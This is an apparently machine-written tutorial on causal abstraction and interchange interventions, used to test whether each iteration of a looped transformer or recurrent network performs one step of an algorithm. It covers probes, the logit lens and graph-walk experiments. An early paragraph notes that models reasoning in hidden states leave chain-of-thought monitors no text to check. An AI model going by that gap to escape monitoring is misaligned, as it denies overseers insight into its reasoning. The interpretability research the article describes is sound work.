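# Interchange interventions and causal abstraction: testing whether an iteration of a recurrent network performs a step of an algorithm

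## Recurrent networks, algorithm steps and the limits of decoding

A recurrent neural network applies the same weights repeatedly. Each application, called an iteration, turns the current hidden state, a vector or set of vectors holding the network's intermediate results, into the next one. This resembles a loop in a computer program. If a problem needs eight operations and a network solves it in eight iterations, each iteration might perform one step of an algorithm, meaning a single operation such as following one edge of a graph. Whether it does depends on what the network learned in training, and reading the hidden states is not enough to find out.

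The question matters in practice because it affects how language models can be monitored. Many models reason by writing out intermediate text, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes how an automated monitor can read that text and flag harmful conduct. Models that reason in hidden states give up the readable text for efficiency, according to *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026). A monitor then has no text to check, so any account of the reasoning has to come from the hidden states.

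### Recurrence over time and over depth

The older kind of recurrent network reads a sequence one token at a time, a token being a word, a symbol or some other unit of input. Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, write the update as

$$h_t = \phi(h_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad h_0 = 0,$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $\phi$ is the same function at every position. In the plainest version, $\phi$ multiplies the token and the old state by two fixed matrices, adds the results and squashes the sum.

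The gated recurrent unit (GRU) and the long short-term memory (LSTM) add gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much old content survives each iteration. A GRU keeps one vector and updates it as a weighted average of the old state and a newly computed candidate, $h_t = (1-z_t)h_{t-1} + z_t\tilde{h}_t$. An LSTM keeps two vectors: a memory cell, $c_t = f_t c_{t-1} + i_t \tilde{c}_t$, and an output, $h_t = o_t \tanh(c_t)$, where the gate $o_t$ controls how much of the cell is exposed. Both vectors feed into the next iteration, so copying an LSTM's state requires copying both. In either network, earlier tokens can affect later predictions only through the state, a property that *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (Grant, Goodman and McClelland, 2025) calls Markovian.

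A looped transformer repeats over depth instead. An ordinary transformer is a stack of layers, each with its own weights, that holds one vector per token position and moves information between positions through a mechanism called attention. A looped transformer sends those vectors through the same block of layers several times. Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Transformers*, a survey of the field, give the basic form:

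$$h_0 = P(x), \qquad h_{r+1} = F_\theta(h_r), \qquad \hat{y} = G(h_R).$$

Here $P$ turns the input into a first hidden state, $F_\theta$ is the shared block, and $G$ turns the state after $R$ iterations into a prediction. Models differ in how much of the network they loop. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) compares two large looped language models. Ouro loops its entire stack of layers, while Huginn loops only a four-layer core. In every case, the hidden state is a table with one vector for each token position, and each iteration updates the whole table at once.

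Designs also differ in whether the input enters once or at every iteration. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, study one model of each sort. With $e$ for the embedded input and $B$ for the shared block, the two update rules are

$$\text{without re-injection:}\quad h^{(0)} = e, \quad h^{(t+1)} = B(h^{(t)})$$

$$\text{with re-injection:}\quad h^{(0)} = 0, \quad h^{(t+1)} = B(h^{(t)} + e).$$

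Designers re-inject the input mainly to stabilise training, according to *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues, 2026). Because re-injection supplies the problem again at each iteration, the hidden state needs to record only progress, such as the current place in a graph. Without re-injection, the state must also carry the whole problem forward, including every edge of the graph.

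### Tasks with known intermediate states

To test whether a network's third iteration performs an algorithm's third step, researchers need to know what that step should produce. Natural text doesn't provide this ground truth, as Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inside the Loop*, so researchers use small artificial tasks.

Sesodia and colleagues use a task called permutation traversal. The model reads the edges of a 16-node cycle in shuffled order, then a start node $s$ and a number of hops $H$, and has to name the node $H$ edges after $s$. If $\pi$ is the permutation that sends each node to its successor, the answer is $\pi^H(s)$, and the intermediate nodes are $\pi(s)$, $\pi^2(s)$ and so on. One example starts at node 3 with $H = 4$, passes through 11, 6 and 2, and ends at 9. Training never rewards the model for naming an intermediate node.

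Function composition generalises this. The input is a starting value $s_0$ followed by operators $o_1, \dots, o_H$, and each operator transforms the running value by $s_k = T_{o_k}(s_{k-1})$. Liang and colleagues use a knowledge-graph version, in which the values are entities and the operators are relations between them, and a polynomial version, in which $s_k = (s_{k-1}x_k + 1) \bmod M$. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses permutations of a few objects as the operators and has the model report the running product at every position, so every intermediate value can be checked against a correct answer.

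Counting is a suitable task for networks that read one token at a time. In Grant and colleagues' version, the network reads between 1 and 20 demonstration tokens, followed by a trigger token. It must then produce as many response tokens as there were demonstration tokens and stop. No token stands for a number, so if the network keeps a count, it learned to do so from the sequences alone.

But we know these intermediate states only relative to an algorithm, and usually more than one algorithm fits. A counter can count up during the demonstration and back down during the response, or keep two tallies and stop when they match. Both methods give the same output. Similarly, on a 16-node cycle, twelve hops forward end at the same node as four hops backward.

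Some tasks let a network discard the textbook values. In the polynomial task with $M = 30$ and a multiplier of 15, the running values 2 and 4 both lead to 1, so a network with advance information that such a multiplier is coming needs to track only whether the value is odd or even. With a prime modulus and nonzero multipliers, different values never lead to the same result. Liang and colleagues found models with a modulus of 50 that answered correctly on inputs longer than any in training, although the earlier textbook values were only weakly readable from their states. Failing to find the expected intermediate values is therefore evidence against one particular algorithm, but the network may run another.

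### Why shared weights do not settle the matter

A block with shared weights is the same function at every iteration, but a function can do different things to different inputs. For example, a computer procedure with an if-statement may advance a calculation on one call and return its argument unchanged on the next. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) argue in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* that weight sharing alone does not specify what a given iteration of a looped transformer does, because the state entering the block changes. Some models also receive explicit information about which iteration they are on. Those of Sesodia and colleagues add to the state a learned vector that differs from one iteration to the next, although three of four retrained models still solved the task without it.

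A loss computed only on the final answer also doesn't require each iteration to perform a step of the algorithm, because every sequence of hidden states that leads to the right node scores equally well.

Wu and colleagues trained a two-layer block, looped eight times, to follow eight edges of a graph, with a loss on the final answer only. They then applied the output head after each iteration to see which node it predicted. In the same model, the predicted node advanced mostly one edge per iteration on some walks and mostly two on others, where it stayed at the target after reaching it. In a second model, which had six iterations for the same eight edges, the predicted node advanced at irregular speeds.

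They also trained five pairs of models with the same architecture, starting weights and inputs. One model in each pair had only the final-answer loss, and the other also had a loss that rewarded it for naming the $t$-th node after iteration $t$. When given a ninth iteration, the models with only the final-answer loss kept their answer, while the others advanced by one more edge. So the same architecture can learn to "advance until done, then hold" or to "always advance", depending on the training loss, and answers at iteration eight would not show which it had learned.

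Zhang and colleagues found a more regular pattern, which is perhaps harder to reconcile with the idea that one iteration performs one step. In their models, the solved part of the sequence grows by a steady number of positions per iteration, and the number of iterations allowed in training sets that rate. On products of permutations of four objects, models advanced 0.51 positions per iteration when trained with two iterations per position, 1.00 with one per position, 2.00 with one for every two positions, and 4.00 with one for every four. Ordinary transformers learn a parallel method on this family of tasks, while the looped models worked through the sequence serially, so weight sharing affected the method but did not set the pace. Models performed one step per iteration when they were trained with exactly as many iterations as there were steps. One exception is parity (whether a string contains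 an odd number of ones), where models never advanced more slowly than roughly one position per iteration, however many iterations they were allowed.

### What probes and the logit lens read

If a network's architecture does not settle the question, a researcher can examine its hidden states with a probe, a small model fitted to those states after the network has been trained. A linear probe predicts a quantity $f$ from a state $a$ by $\hat{f} = W^\top a + b$. To check whether the state after iteration 3 contains the third node of a walk, the researcher collects that state on thousands of prompts, labels each with the correct third node, fits the probe on most of them and scores it on the rest. Because a flexible probe may find patterns in anything, Sesodia and colleagues subtract the accuracy of a control probe fitted to shuffled labels and call the difference selectivity.

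High selectivity means that a linear map can extract the information. Low selectivity is harder to interpret because the information may be absent, or it may be present but not linearly readable, a distinction made in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026).

The logit lens, introduced by the blogger nostalgebraist in 2020, applies the model's own output head to an intermediate state, with no fitted parameters. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, write it as $z_i = \mathrm{RMSNorm}(s_i)W_U$, which rescales the state $s_i$ and multiplies it by the matrix $W_U$ to get a score for each word in the vocabulary. These are the scores the model would output if its computation stopped at that state.

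The logit lens is in one way more objective than a probe, but the choice of readout still matters a lot. Lu and colleagues gave Huginn simple arithmetic problems and decoded the output of the last layer in its loop. The logit lens returned words such as "unity" and "friendships", but when they passed the same state through Huginn's closing layers before the output head, they got digits. At the first layer of the loop the pattern reversed, with digits from the logit lens and generic words like "clarification" from the longer route.

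Both tools have a deeper limitation, because they show what someone can read from a state, while the hypothesis concerns what later iterations do with it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a state can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation uses. In a model trained only on its final output, the head never normally reads an intermediate state, and the remaining iterations may use quite different parts of that state from those the logit lens reads. Leftovers are probably a bigger problem in recurrent networks. Liang and colleagues found intermediate values that remained readable after further iterations, although by then the network could hardly use them for the next step.

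Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, give an example from an ordinary, unlooped language model, Llama-2-7B. They prompted it with people's names followed by "was born in 19" and fitted linear probes for birth year to the state at the end of the name. An ordinary least-squares probe had the lowest decoding error of the directions they compared, 0.067, against 0.25 for a ridge probe, whose fit penalises large weights. They then replaced the component of one person's state along each probe's direction with the same component of another person's state, and measured the squared error between the predicted decade and the second person's. The error was 13.7 for the least-squares direction, the same as with no intervention, and 7.1 for the ridge direction.

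The explanation is in the fitting formula. Along each principal direction of the data (the uncorrelated axes along which the states vary), the probe's weight is

$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(z, f)}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n},$$

where $z$ is the state's coordinate along that direction, $\sigma^2$ its variance, $n$ the number of examples and $\lambda$ the penalty. Least squares sets $\lambda$ to zero. A direction that barely varies then has a tiny denominator, and the faintest correlation with birth year earns it an enormous weight, whether or not the network uses it.

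Emneby and colleagues scored these probes on the data they had fitted them to, which favors least squares. But overfitting cannot fully explain the failure, because they also found it in a small transformer for which they could enumerate every possible input of up to eight tokens. There, the least-squares probe decoded best, but interventions along its directions had about a hundred times the error of interventions along the ridge probe's.

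### From reading a state to replacing it

Testing whether the network uses the decoded information requires changing the state and watching the output. The simplest change is to delete the direction that a probe found and see whether accuracy drops. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports two problems with this test. The information often survives elsewhere in the state, so a small drop does not mean the network can do without it. A large drop does not mean the network needed that variable either, because deleting arbitrary directions also does damage. Even a deletion that avoided both problems would provide little evidence about which step of an algorithm the state belonged to.

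An interchange intervention copies part of the network's state from one run into another, which allows a sharper prediction. The base input is the earlier walk from node 3 to node 9. The source input has the same cycle and number of hops but starts at node 0, so its correct answer is 7. We run the network on both inputs and, after the second iteration, replace the base run's state at the positions where the answer will appear with the source run's state at the same positions. The remaining iterations of the base run then finish as usual. If those positions hold the current place in the walk and the later iterations continue from it, the network should output 7. If it still outputs 9, whatever a probe can read at those positions does not determine the answer from that point on.

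An interchange intervention is more informative when it copies only the part of the hidden state that the hypothesis ties to one variable. In a looped transformer without re-injection, later iterations receive only the hidden state, so copying the entire table of vectors replays the source run whatever algorithm the network uses. Suppose a GRU solves the counting task by counting up and then down, with one part of its state for the count and another for whether it is still reading demonstrations. The base run is writing responses and has two left, while the source run is still reading and has counted seven demonstrations. Copying the whole state would put the base run back into reading. If the hypothesis is right, copying only the count should make the base run write seven more responses and then stop.

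## Turning "one iteration does one step" into a testable hypothesis

We can learn about an algorithm from a swap between two runs only if we have first worked out what the algorithm would do after the same swap. The claim that one iteration performs one step is too vague for this, because it leaves open which quantity a step changes and where in the hidden state the network stores it. Causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more detailed one, requires researchers to specify both.

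*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) turned the theory into a procedure for neural networks. Researchers write the hypothesized algorithm as a causal model and search for parts of the network that correspond to its variables. They then use interchange interventions to test whether those parts have the same effects as the variables. Later versions of the theory generalized the definitions, but this test is still central.

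### Writing the algorithm as a causal model

A causal model consists of variables, each with a set of possible values, and one rule per variable that computes its value from the others. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) call an assignment of values a solution if it satisfies every rule. If no variable depends on itself, even indirectly, each input has exactly one solution. An intervention replaces one variable's rule with a constant and leaves the other rules in place, so the new value affects everything downstream.

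For the task of following $H$ edges from a start node $s$, where $\pi$ sends each node to its successor, the natural causal model is

$$V_0 = s, \qquad V_k = \pi(V_{k-1}) \;\text{ for } k = 1, \dots, H, \qquad Y = V_H.$$

This is the high-level model, the hypothesized algorithm with named variables. If we set $V_2$ to some node $v$, the first two hops no longer affect the output, which becomes $Y = \pi^{H-2}(v)$. The single rule $Y = \pi^H(s)$ gives the same answer as this model on every input, but it has no intermediate variables to intervene on, so it doesn't specify how the network computes the answer.

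The same algorithm can have causal models at several levels of detail. *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) shows this with bubble sort, which repeatedly passes over a list and swaps neighbors that are out of order. The most detailed model has a variable for every comparison. A coarser one keeps only the list after each pass, and the coarsest keeps only the unsorted and the sorted list. A hypothesis about iterations belongs at the middle level because it needs a variable for the result of each step, without specifying how the layers inside the block compute that result.

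### Matching variables to parts of the hidden state

The second ingredient is an alignment. It assigns each high-level variable $X$ a cell $\Pi_X$, which is a set of the network's activations, and a map $\tau_X$ from the cell's values to the values of $X$. Cells must not overlap, and a leftover cell holds all activations not assigned to any variable. In the models of Sesodia and colleagues, for example, the cell for $V_2$ might be the 256 numbers at the position just before the answer, after iteration 2. The map $\tau_{V_2}$ would send each vector of these numbers to one of the 16 nodes.

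The cell to replace has to be chosen carefully. Sesodia and colleagues write nodes 10 to 15 as two digits, and they first replaced the state only at the position that predicts the first digit. That changed the first digit, but the second digit followed the source input in under a tenth of cases, so they also replaced the state at the first digit's own position, which predicts the second digit.

A cell may also have to move between iterations. In the knowledge-graph task of Liang and colleagues, the high-level model is $e_k = r_k(e_{k-1})$, where each relation $r_k$ leads from one entity to the next. The model that receives the input again at every iteration keeps the current entity at the answer position. The model that receives the input only once writes $e_k$ at the position of the $k$-th relation, so its current entity moves along the sequence. Both models fit the same algorithm, but using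 the first model's alignment on the second would copy the wrong vectors.

When a swap fails, either the algorithm or the alignment may be wrong. Stanford AI Lab notes in a blog post on the method that testing the wrong alignments can miss causal structure that exists, and that the number of possible alignments is enormous. Cells don't have to consist of whole activations, since distributed interventions swap directions that span many activations.

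### Interchange interventions and constructive abstraction

The interchange intervention comes from a 2020 paper by Geiger, Richardson and Potts. Geiger and colleagues illustrated it in 2021 with a network that adds three numbers, $x + y + z$. The hypothesis is that the network first computes $U = x + y$ and stores the sum at some location $L$. The base input is $(1, 2, 3)$ and the source input is $(4, 5, 6)$. In the high-level model, we replace the base run's $U = 3$ with the source run's $U = 9$, and the output becomes $9 + 3 = 12$. This output is called the counterfactual target, and it differs from both ordinary answers, 6 and 15. We then copy the activations at $L$ from the network's source run into its base run and check whether the network also outputs 12.

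Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026), in *PLOT*, use a compact notation for the two swaps. With $\mathcal{A}$ for the high-level model, $\mathcal{N}$ for the network, and $x_b$ and $x_s$ for the base and source inputs, the test is whether

$$\underbrace{\mathcal{A}\big(x_b;\ \mathrm{do}(U \leftarrow U(x_s))\big)}_{\text{counterfactual target}} = \underbrace{\mathcal{N}\big(x_b;\ \mathrm{do}(L \leftarrow L(x_s))\big)}_{\text{output after the swap}},$$

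where $\mathrm{do}$ marks an intervention. If the inputs are digits from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs. Suppose the equality holds for all of them, and a matching test succeeds for the location that stores $z$. The 2021 paper then concludes that the high-level model is a constructive abstraction of the network.

The journal version defines the operation for any causal model $\mathcal{M}$. An interchange intervention fixes a set of variables $\mathbf{X}$ to

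$$\mathrm{Proj}_{\mathbf{X}}\big(\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{M}_{x_s})\big),$$

which means solving the model on the source input and keeping only the values of $\mathbf{X}$. One intervention may also take different variables from different sources. The maps $\tau_X$ combine into a map $\tau$, which translates a complete state of the network into values for the high-level variables, and a map $\omega$, which translates interventions. The high-level model $\mathcal{A}$ is a constructive abstraction of $\mathcal{N}$ under the alignment if

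$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{N}_i)\big) = \mathrm{Solve}\big(\mathcal{A}_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers. We can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or we can translate the intervention first and run the algorithm. Both routes must lead to the same values.

This definition is stricter than the 2021 equation in one way, because it compares all the high-level variables and not only the output. It changed slightly between the 2023 preprint and the journal version. The preprint matched an intervention on the network to one on the algorithm by comparing all the complete states compatible with each. The journal version considers interventions that fix whole cells and translates the values in those cells.

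In an interchange analysis, researchers don't know in advance which vectors stand for node 6, so they define $\tau$ by labeling each vector with the value that the algorithm has on the same input. If the second node of a walk is 6, for example, the vector in the cell for $V_2$ gets the label 6. If two inputs produce the same vector but different nodes, no consistent labeling exists and the hypothesis is false. Otherwise, the labels agree with the algorithm on every unaltered run by construction, so nearly all the evidence has to come from swaps.

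### Interchange-intervention accuracy

By definition, abstraction must hold in every case, and checking every case is feasible only for tiny problems. *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability* includes a hand-built network that compares two pairs of shapes and has 81 possible inputs. Even there, swapping one variable gives 6,561 combinations of base and source inputs, and swapping two variables from separate sources gives 531,441. A 16-node cycle can be ordered in $15!$ ways, or about 1.3 trillion, before we choose a start node.

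Researchers therefore sample pairs and report interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA), a score that *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability* traces to work by Geiger and coauthors in 2022. For $n$ pairs, it is the share on which the network's output after the swap, $\hat{y}$, equals the counterfactual target $y^*$:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat{y}(x_b^{(j)}, x_s^{(j)}) = y^*(x_b^{(j)}, x_s^{(j)})\big].$$

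If the base and source are always the same input, IIA is ordinary accuracy. When they differ, IIA is a stricter test, and Stanford AI Lab reports that networks with perfect ordinary accuracy can still have imperfect IIA. A high score supports the alignment on the sampled pairs, but Chang and colleagues point out that it does not by itself establish a constructive abstraction.

### The condition for one iteration

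For a loop, the general definition reduces to a condition on a single iteration. Let $F$ be one iteration of the network, $f$ one step of the algorithm, and $\tau$ the map from hidden states to the algorithm's variables. The step hypothesis is

$$\tau(F(h)) = f(\tau(h)).$$

Running an iteration of the network and then reading off the variables must give the same result as reading off the variables and then performing a step of the algorithm. Mathematicians say that the two routes commute.

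In the walk, the algorithm's state has three parts: the graph $\pi$, the current node $v$ and the number of hops still to go, $k$. The step is

$$f(\pi, v, k) = \begin{cases} (\pi,\ \pi(v),\ k-1) & \text{if } k > 0,\\ (\pi,\ v,\ 0) & \text{if } k = 0.\end{cases}$$

The second line makes the algorithm hold its answer once it has finished. Some of Wu and colleagues' models kept advancing when given an extra iteration, so for those we would need an $f$ without that line.

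If the condition holds at every state in a run, we can apply it repeatedly to get $\tau(F^n(h)) = f^n(\tau(h))$. This lets an experimenter make a swap in the middle of a run and predict the final output.

The condition has to hold both for natural states, which the network reaches on ordinary inputs, and for swapped states, which combine the base run's graph and hop count with the source run's current node. For a swapped state, $\tau(\tilde{h}) = (\pi_b, v_s, k_b)$, so the next iteration should move to $\pi_b(v_s)$. Testing only natural states would not rule out a network that writes the correct node at the answer position after each iteration but never reads it again, because it computes the answer elsewhere. This network satisfies the condition on natural states, but after a swap its next node would still come from the base run, and the condition would fail.

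In practice, it is hard to check one iteration on its own. The state one iteration after a swap is usually a vector that the network never produced on an ordinary input, so the labeling gives it no value. Experimenters instead run the remaining iterations and compare outputs. A swap after iteration $t$ of $R$ therefore tests $R - t$ iterations together, and it tests a single iteration only when $t = R - 1$.

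The condition changes slightly for the other architectures. If the input enters at every iteration, the condition becomes $\tau(F(h, x)) = f(\tau(h), x)$. The same condition applies to a GRU or an LSTM, where $x$ is the next token. For a counter, $f$ would add one whenever $x$ is a demonstration token. If the network also receives the iteration number, $F$ becomes $F_t$, and the condition has to hold for each $t$.

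The high-level state must also contain everything that determines the next step. Wu and colleagues froze a model that had run six iterations on an eight-edge walk and trained linear maps to adjust its state before one more iteration. With one map, the extra iteration led to the next node in 99.6% of cases, compared with 48.2% without any map. With another, it led to the node two edges ahead in 98.2% of cases. So the same frozen block can take a one-edge or a two-edge step depending on its input state. A high-level model of that block would need a variable for step length, as well as the current node and the hops remaining.

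### Rival hypotheses about the same run

A correct final answer is compatible with many schedules. Let $m_t$ be the number of hops that the state at the answer position has completed after iteration $t$. The main hypotheses are:

- one hop per iteration, $m_t = \min(t, H)$
- $r$ hops per iteration, $m_t = \min(rt, H)$
- look-ahead by one, $m_t = \min(t+1, H)$, as when the first iteration makes two hops and later ones make one
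- answer already computed, $m_t = H$, so later iterations only preserve it
- state ignored, in which case the copied part has no effect on the output

Sesodia and colleagues used probes to find when each node of an eight-hop walk first became readable. A two-layer block with 16 iterations made about one hop per iteration in two of three trained copies. An eight-layer block with only four iterations made several hops per iteration. A four-layer block with eight iterations needed about two iterations for its first hop and later caught up by making two hops in one iteration, so $m_t$ need not follow a simple formula. In the third copy of the 16-iteration model, the answer was readable by iteration 10, although the nodes at hops 2 to 7 never were. Probe results like these suggest which schedules to test.

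For every hypothesis except the last, the prediction after a swap has the same form. The source run has made $m_t$ hops on its own graph from its own start node $s_s$, and the base run makes the rest on its graph:

$$y^* = \pi_b^{\,H - m_t}\big(\pi_s^{\,m_t}(s_s)\big).$$

If the network ignores the copied state, it gives the base answer, $\pi_b^H(s_b)$.

### A worked example on six nodes

Consider two cycles on the nodes 0 to 5:

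- $P$: 0 → 3 → 1 → 5 → 2 → 4 → 0
- $S$: 0 → 1 → 3 → 5 → 2 → 4 → 0

A looped transformer has four iterations to make four hops. The base input's path on $P$ is $3 \to 1 \to 5 \to 2 \to 4$. The source input's path on $S$ is $0 \to 1 \to 3 \to 5 \to 2$. After iteration 2, we copy the source run's state at the answer positions into the base run. The other positions still hold the edges of $P$.

If the network makes one hop per iteration, the copied state represents node 3, which the source reaches after two hops. The base run then makes its two remaining hops on $P$, from 3 to 1 to 5, and outputs 5. The network should also output 5 on an ordinary input that starts at node 4 on $P$, since that walk reaches node 3 after two hops. If the network has already computed the answer, the copied state represents node 2, and the network outputs 2. If the network ignores the copied state, it outputs 4.

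Suppose the source starts at node 0 on $P$ instead. Its walk passes through 3, 1 and 5 and again ends at 2. If the network takes one hop per iteration, the copied state stands for node 1, and two more hops on $P$ lead to 5 and then 2. If the network has already computed the answer, the output is also 2. The two hypotheses would agree for any source on the same cycle, because when $\pi_b = \pi_s$, the formula for $y^*$ reduces to $\pi^H(s_s)$, which doesn't depend on $m_t$. The 16-node swap from node 3 to node 0 described earlier has this weakness. An output of 7 there would show that the network uses the copied state, but not how far the walk had progressed.

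A swap can distinguish hypotheses only if they predict different outputs. Using $S$ as the source separates one hop per iteration from an answer already computed, but it does not separate all the other hypotheses. If the network looks ahead by one hop, the copied state stands for node 5, and the one remaining hop on $P$ leads to 2. If it takes two hops per iteration, the source run has already finished, and the output is also 2. A network that runs one hop behind and catches up later would have reached only node 1. Its three remaining hops would lead to 4, as if the swap had no effect.

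A better source input distinguishes more of the hypotheses. Let $Q$ be the cycle 0 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 1 → 5 → 0, and let the source start at node 0 again. The table gives the output that each hypothesis predicts, with the base input unchanged.

| Hypothesis | Source on $S$, after iteration 2 | Source on $P$, after iteration 2 | Source on $Q$, after iteration 2 | Source on $Q$, after iteration 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
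| One hop per iteration | 5 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Two hops per iteration | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Look-ahead by one | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| One hop behind | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Answer already computed | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| State ignored | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Swapping after iteration 2 with the source on $Q$ distinguishes the hypotheses from one another, except that it can't tell whether the network does two hops per iteration or has already computed the answer. Repeating the swap after iteration 1 distinguishes those two as well.

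The choice of pairs also affects IIA. Suppose the hypothesis is one hop per iteration, but the network has already computed its answer by iteration 2. If base and source always share a cycle, the network scores 100%. If they have independent random six-node cycles, it scores 20%, because two hops on the base cycle lead to each of the other five nodes equally often, so the network's answer matches the counterfactual target only by coincidence.

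Sesodia and colleagues ran swaps with a shared cycle and with different cycles. For different cycles, they looked for the node composed from both walks and scored only the cases where it differed from both inputs' ordinary answers. That left 1,721 to 1,780 of 2,000 answers, depending on the iteration. Dropping the rest makes sense, because a network that ignored the swap or had already finished could also output an ordinary answer.

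Even the last two columns of the table rule out only the rivals listed there. On a six-node cycle, four hops forward end at the same node as two hops backward. A network that walked backward, one hop per iteration, would output 1 after both swaps with the source on $Q$, just as a network that had computed its answer from the start would. Separating the two would require another source. Sesodia and colleagues used probes to check for backward walks on twelve-hop questions in a 16-node cycle, where four hops backward would reach the same node. In the 16-iteration model they examined, the probes could read all twelve nodes of the forward walk, with peak selectivity between 0.92 and 0.96, while the three intermediate nodes of the backward route peaked at 0.29.

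## Swapping states between inputs to find what the state carries

The formula for the counterfactual target gives a prediction for any pair of inputs, but most pairs are poor choices for an experiment. If the source differs from the base in its start node, its graph and its number of hops, any of these differences could explain a changed answer. Researchers therefore build the source by changing only one thing in the base. They also choose which token positions to copy, after which iteration to copy them, and whether to copy the state once or repeatedly.

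### Designing a swap

In *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained looped transformers to run Mealy machines, which have a few internal states and respond to each input symbol by changing state and emitting an output. The prompt gives the machine's transition table, then 32 input symbols, and the model has one iteration per symbol. Its prediction of the machine's state after symbol $k$ first becomes correct at iteration $k$. In each pair, the base and source inputs had the same table and the same last 24 symbols, but their first eight symbols left the machine in different states. After iteration 8, they copied only the vector at the eighth symbol's position from the source run into the base run. A simulator computed the counterfactual target, which was every subsequent state and output if the machine continued from the source's state.

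They scored only the 237 of 256 pairs whose target differed from what the base run would have produced without the swap. In each of ten models, the predictions for all 237 pairs matched the target at all 24 remaining positions. To check that copying itself did not alter predictions, they copied a vector back into its own run, and no predictions changed.

Base and source end with the same symbols, so the target is the rest of the source run. A shared ending can hide how far a computation has progressed, as it did for two walks on one cycle in the six-node example. That can't happen here, because each symbol's position in this model receives information only from the table and from symbols up to its own. The vector at the eighth symbol can't depend on the ninth, so it can't already contain the later states.

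A well-chosen source can also show when a computation happens. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) studied continuous-thought models, which feed an output vector back in as the next input instead of turning it into a word. The task was to decide which of two candidate nodes a path from a root node leads to. Cheng and Zhang made the source by swapping the destinations of two edges at one depth in the graph, which switches the correct candidate but keeps the labels, the order of the statements and the number of edges at each node. They then replaced the vector from a single iteration with the one from the source. In the version of the model that answers from these vectors alone, the replacement redirected the answer from early iterations onward when the swapped edges were shallow, but only at later iterations when they were deep. A search outward from the root would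 produce this order, though with eight hops and six iterations, some iterations would have to cover more than one hop.

Researchers usually need a preliminary reading of the states to choose which position and iteration to swap. Zhou and colleagues used the iteration at which the model's own prediction first became correct. In *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to each position and swapped at the furthest point of a chain that the probes could read with high confidence. If the reading is wrong, the swap will probably fail, and researchers can easily mistake the failure for evidence that the network doesn't perform the algorithm.

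After a single replacement, the later iterations process the copied state as usual. In a sustained replacement, the experimenter also overwrites the position at every later iteration with the source's state from that iteration. This stops the base's neighboring positions from rewriting the copied value, but a success no longer shows which of the copied states mattered.

### Walks on a 16-node cycle

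Sesodia and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether each iteration performs one hop. They trained small looped transformers to answer questions of 1 to 15 hops on 16-node cycles. In their notation, a 4×8 model applies a four-layer block eight times. They trained five copies of each model, numbered 42 to 46, from different random starting weights.

All five copies of the looped 4×8 model learned the task. An ordinary transformer with 32 separate layers and about eight times as many parameters never learned it at the same learning rate, but four of five copies did at a lower rate. In one of those four, probes on four-hop questions could read no node beyond the start in the first 25 layers, and then all three intermediate nodes and the answer became readable between layers 26 and 30. In the looped model, the nodes became readable in order and a few layers apart, a pattern that Sesodia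 and colleagues call a staircase. A network can therefore learn the task without the nodes becoming readable gradually.

Models with more iterations made fewer hops in each one. Two 2×16 copies made about one hop per iteration, while the 8×4 model made several. The 2×16 copies finished eight-hop questions by iteration 12 and made no further hops.

The logit lens results were less consistent. In one copy of the 4×8 model, the output head predicted the node at hop $t$ after iteration $t$, with a probability that rose from 0.53 at hop 4 to 1.00 at hop 7. It never assigned more than 0.10 probability to nodes the walk had already passed, although probes could still decode them for about two more iterations. In the other copies, the head predicted only the final answer.

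To test whether the network uses these states, Sesodia and colleagues swapped them between six-hop questions in the 4×8 model. They replaced the states once, at the two positions that predict the answer's digits. In the first test, the source question had the same cycle as the base question but a different start node. In the second, it had the same start node but a different cycle, and they looked for the composed node, which is where a walk ends if it starts on the source's cycle and finishes on the base's.

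| Copy of the 4×8 model | Same cycle: share of answers that match the source's | Different cycles: share that match the composed node |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 1.00 from iteration 6 | up to 0.19, after iteration 5 |
| 43 | 1.00 from iteration 2 | at most 0.06 |
| 44 | 1.00 from iteration 2 | at most 0.06 |
| 45 | 0.97 after iteration 2, then at least 0.998 | at most 0.06 |
| 46 | 0.46 to 0.70 | at most 0.06 |

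Even without a swap, copy 46 answers only 76% of six-hop questions correctly. An untrained model gave neither the source's nor the base's answer in either test. Chance is 1 in 16, or about 0.06, so only copy 42 composed the two walks more often than chance, and no copy of the 2×16 model did.

The same-cycle test shows that the copied positions determine the answer, and in two of the copies they do so from as early as iteration 2. But as with the six-node cycles, a test with a source on the same cycle can't show how far the source's walk had gone.

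The different-cycle test can distinguish a state that holds the current node from one that holds the finished answer or only the start node. A state that held the finished answer would lead to the source's answer, and one that held only the start node would lead to the base's, since both walks start at the same node. To reach the composed node, the network has to store the node it has reached on the source's cycle and then follow the base's edges from there, as it would if each iteration moved the stored node one step.

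### What the failed test leaves open

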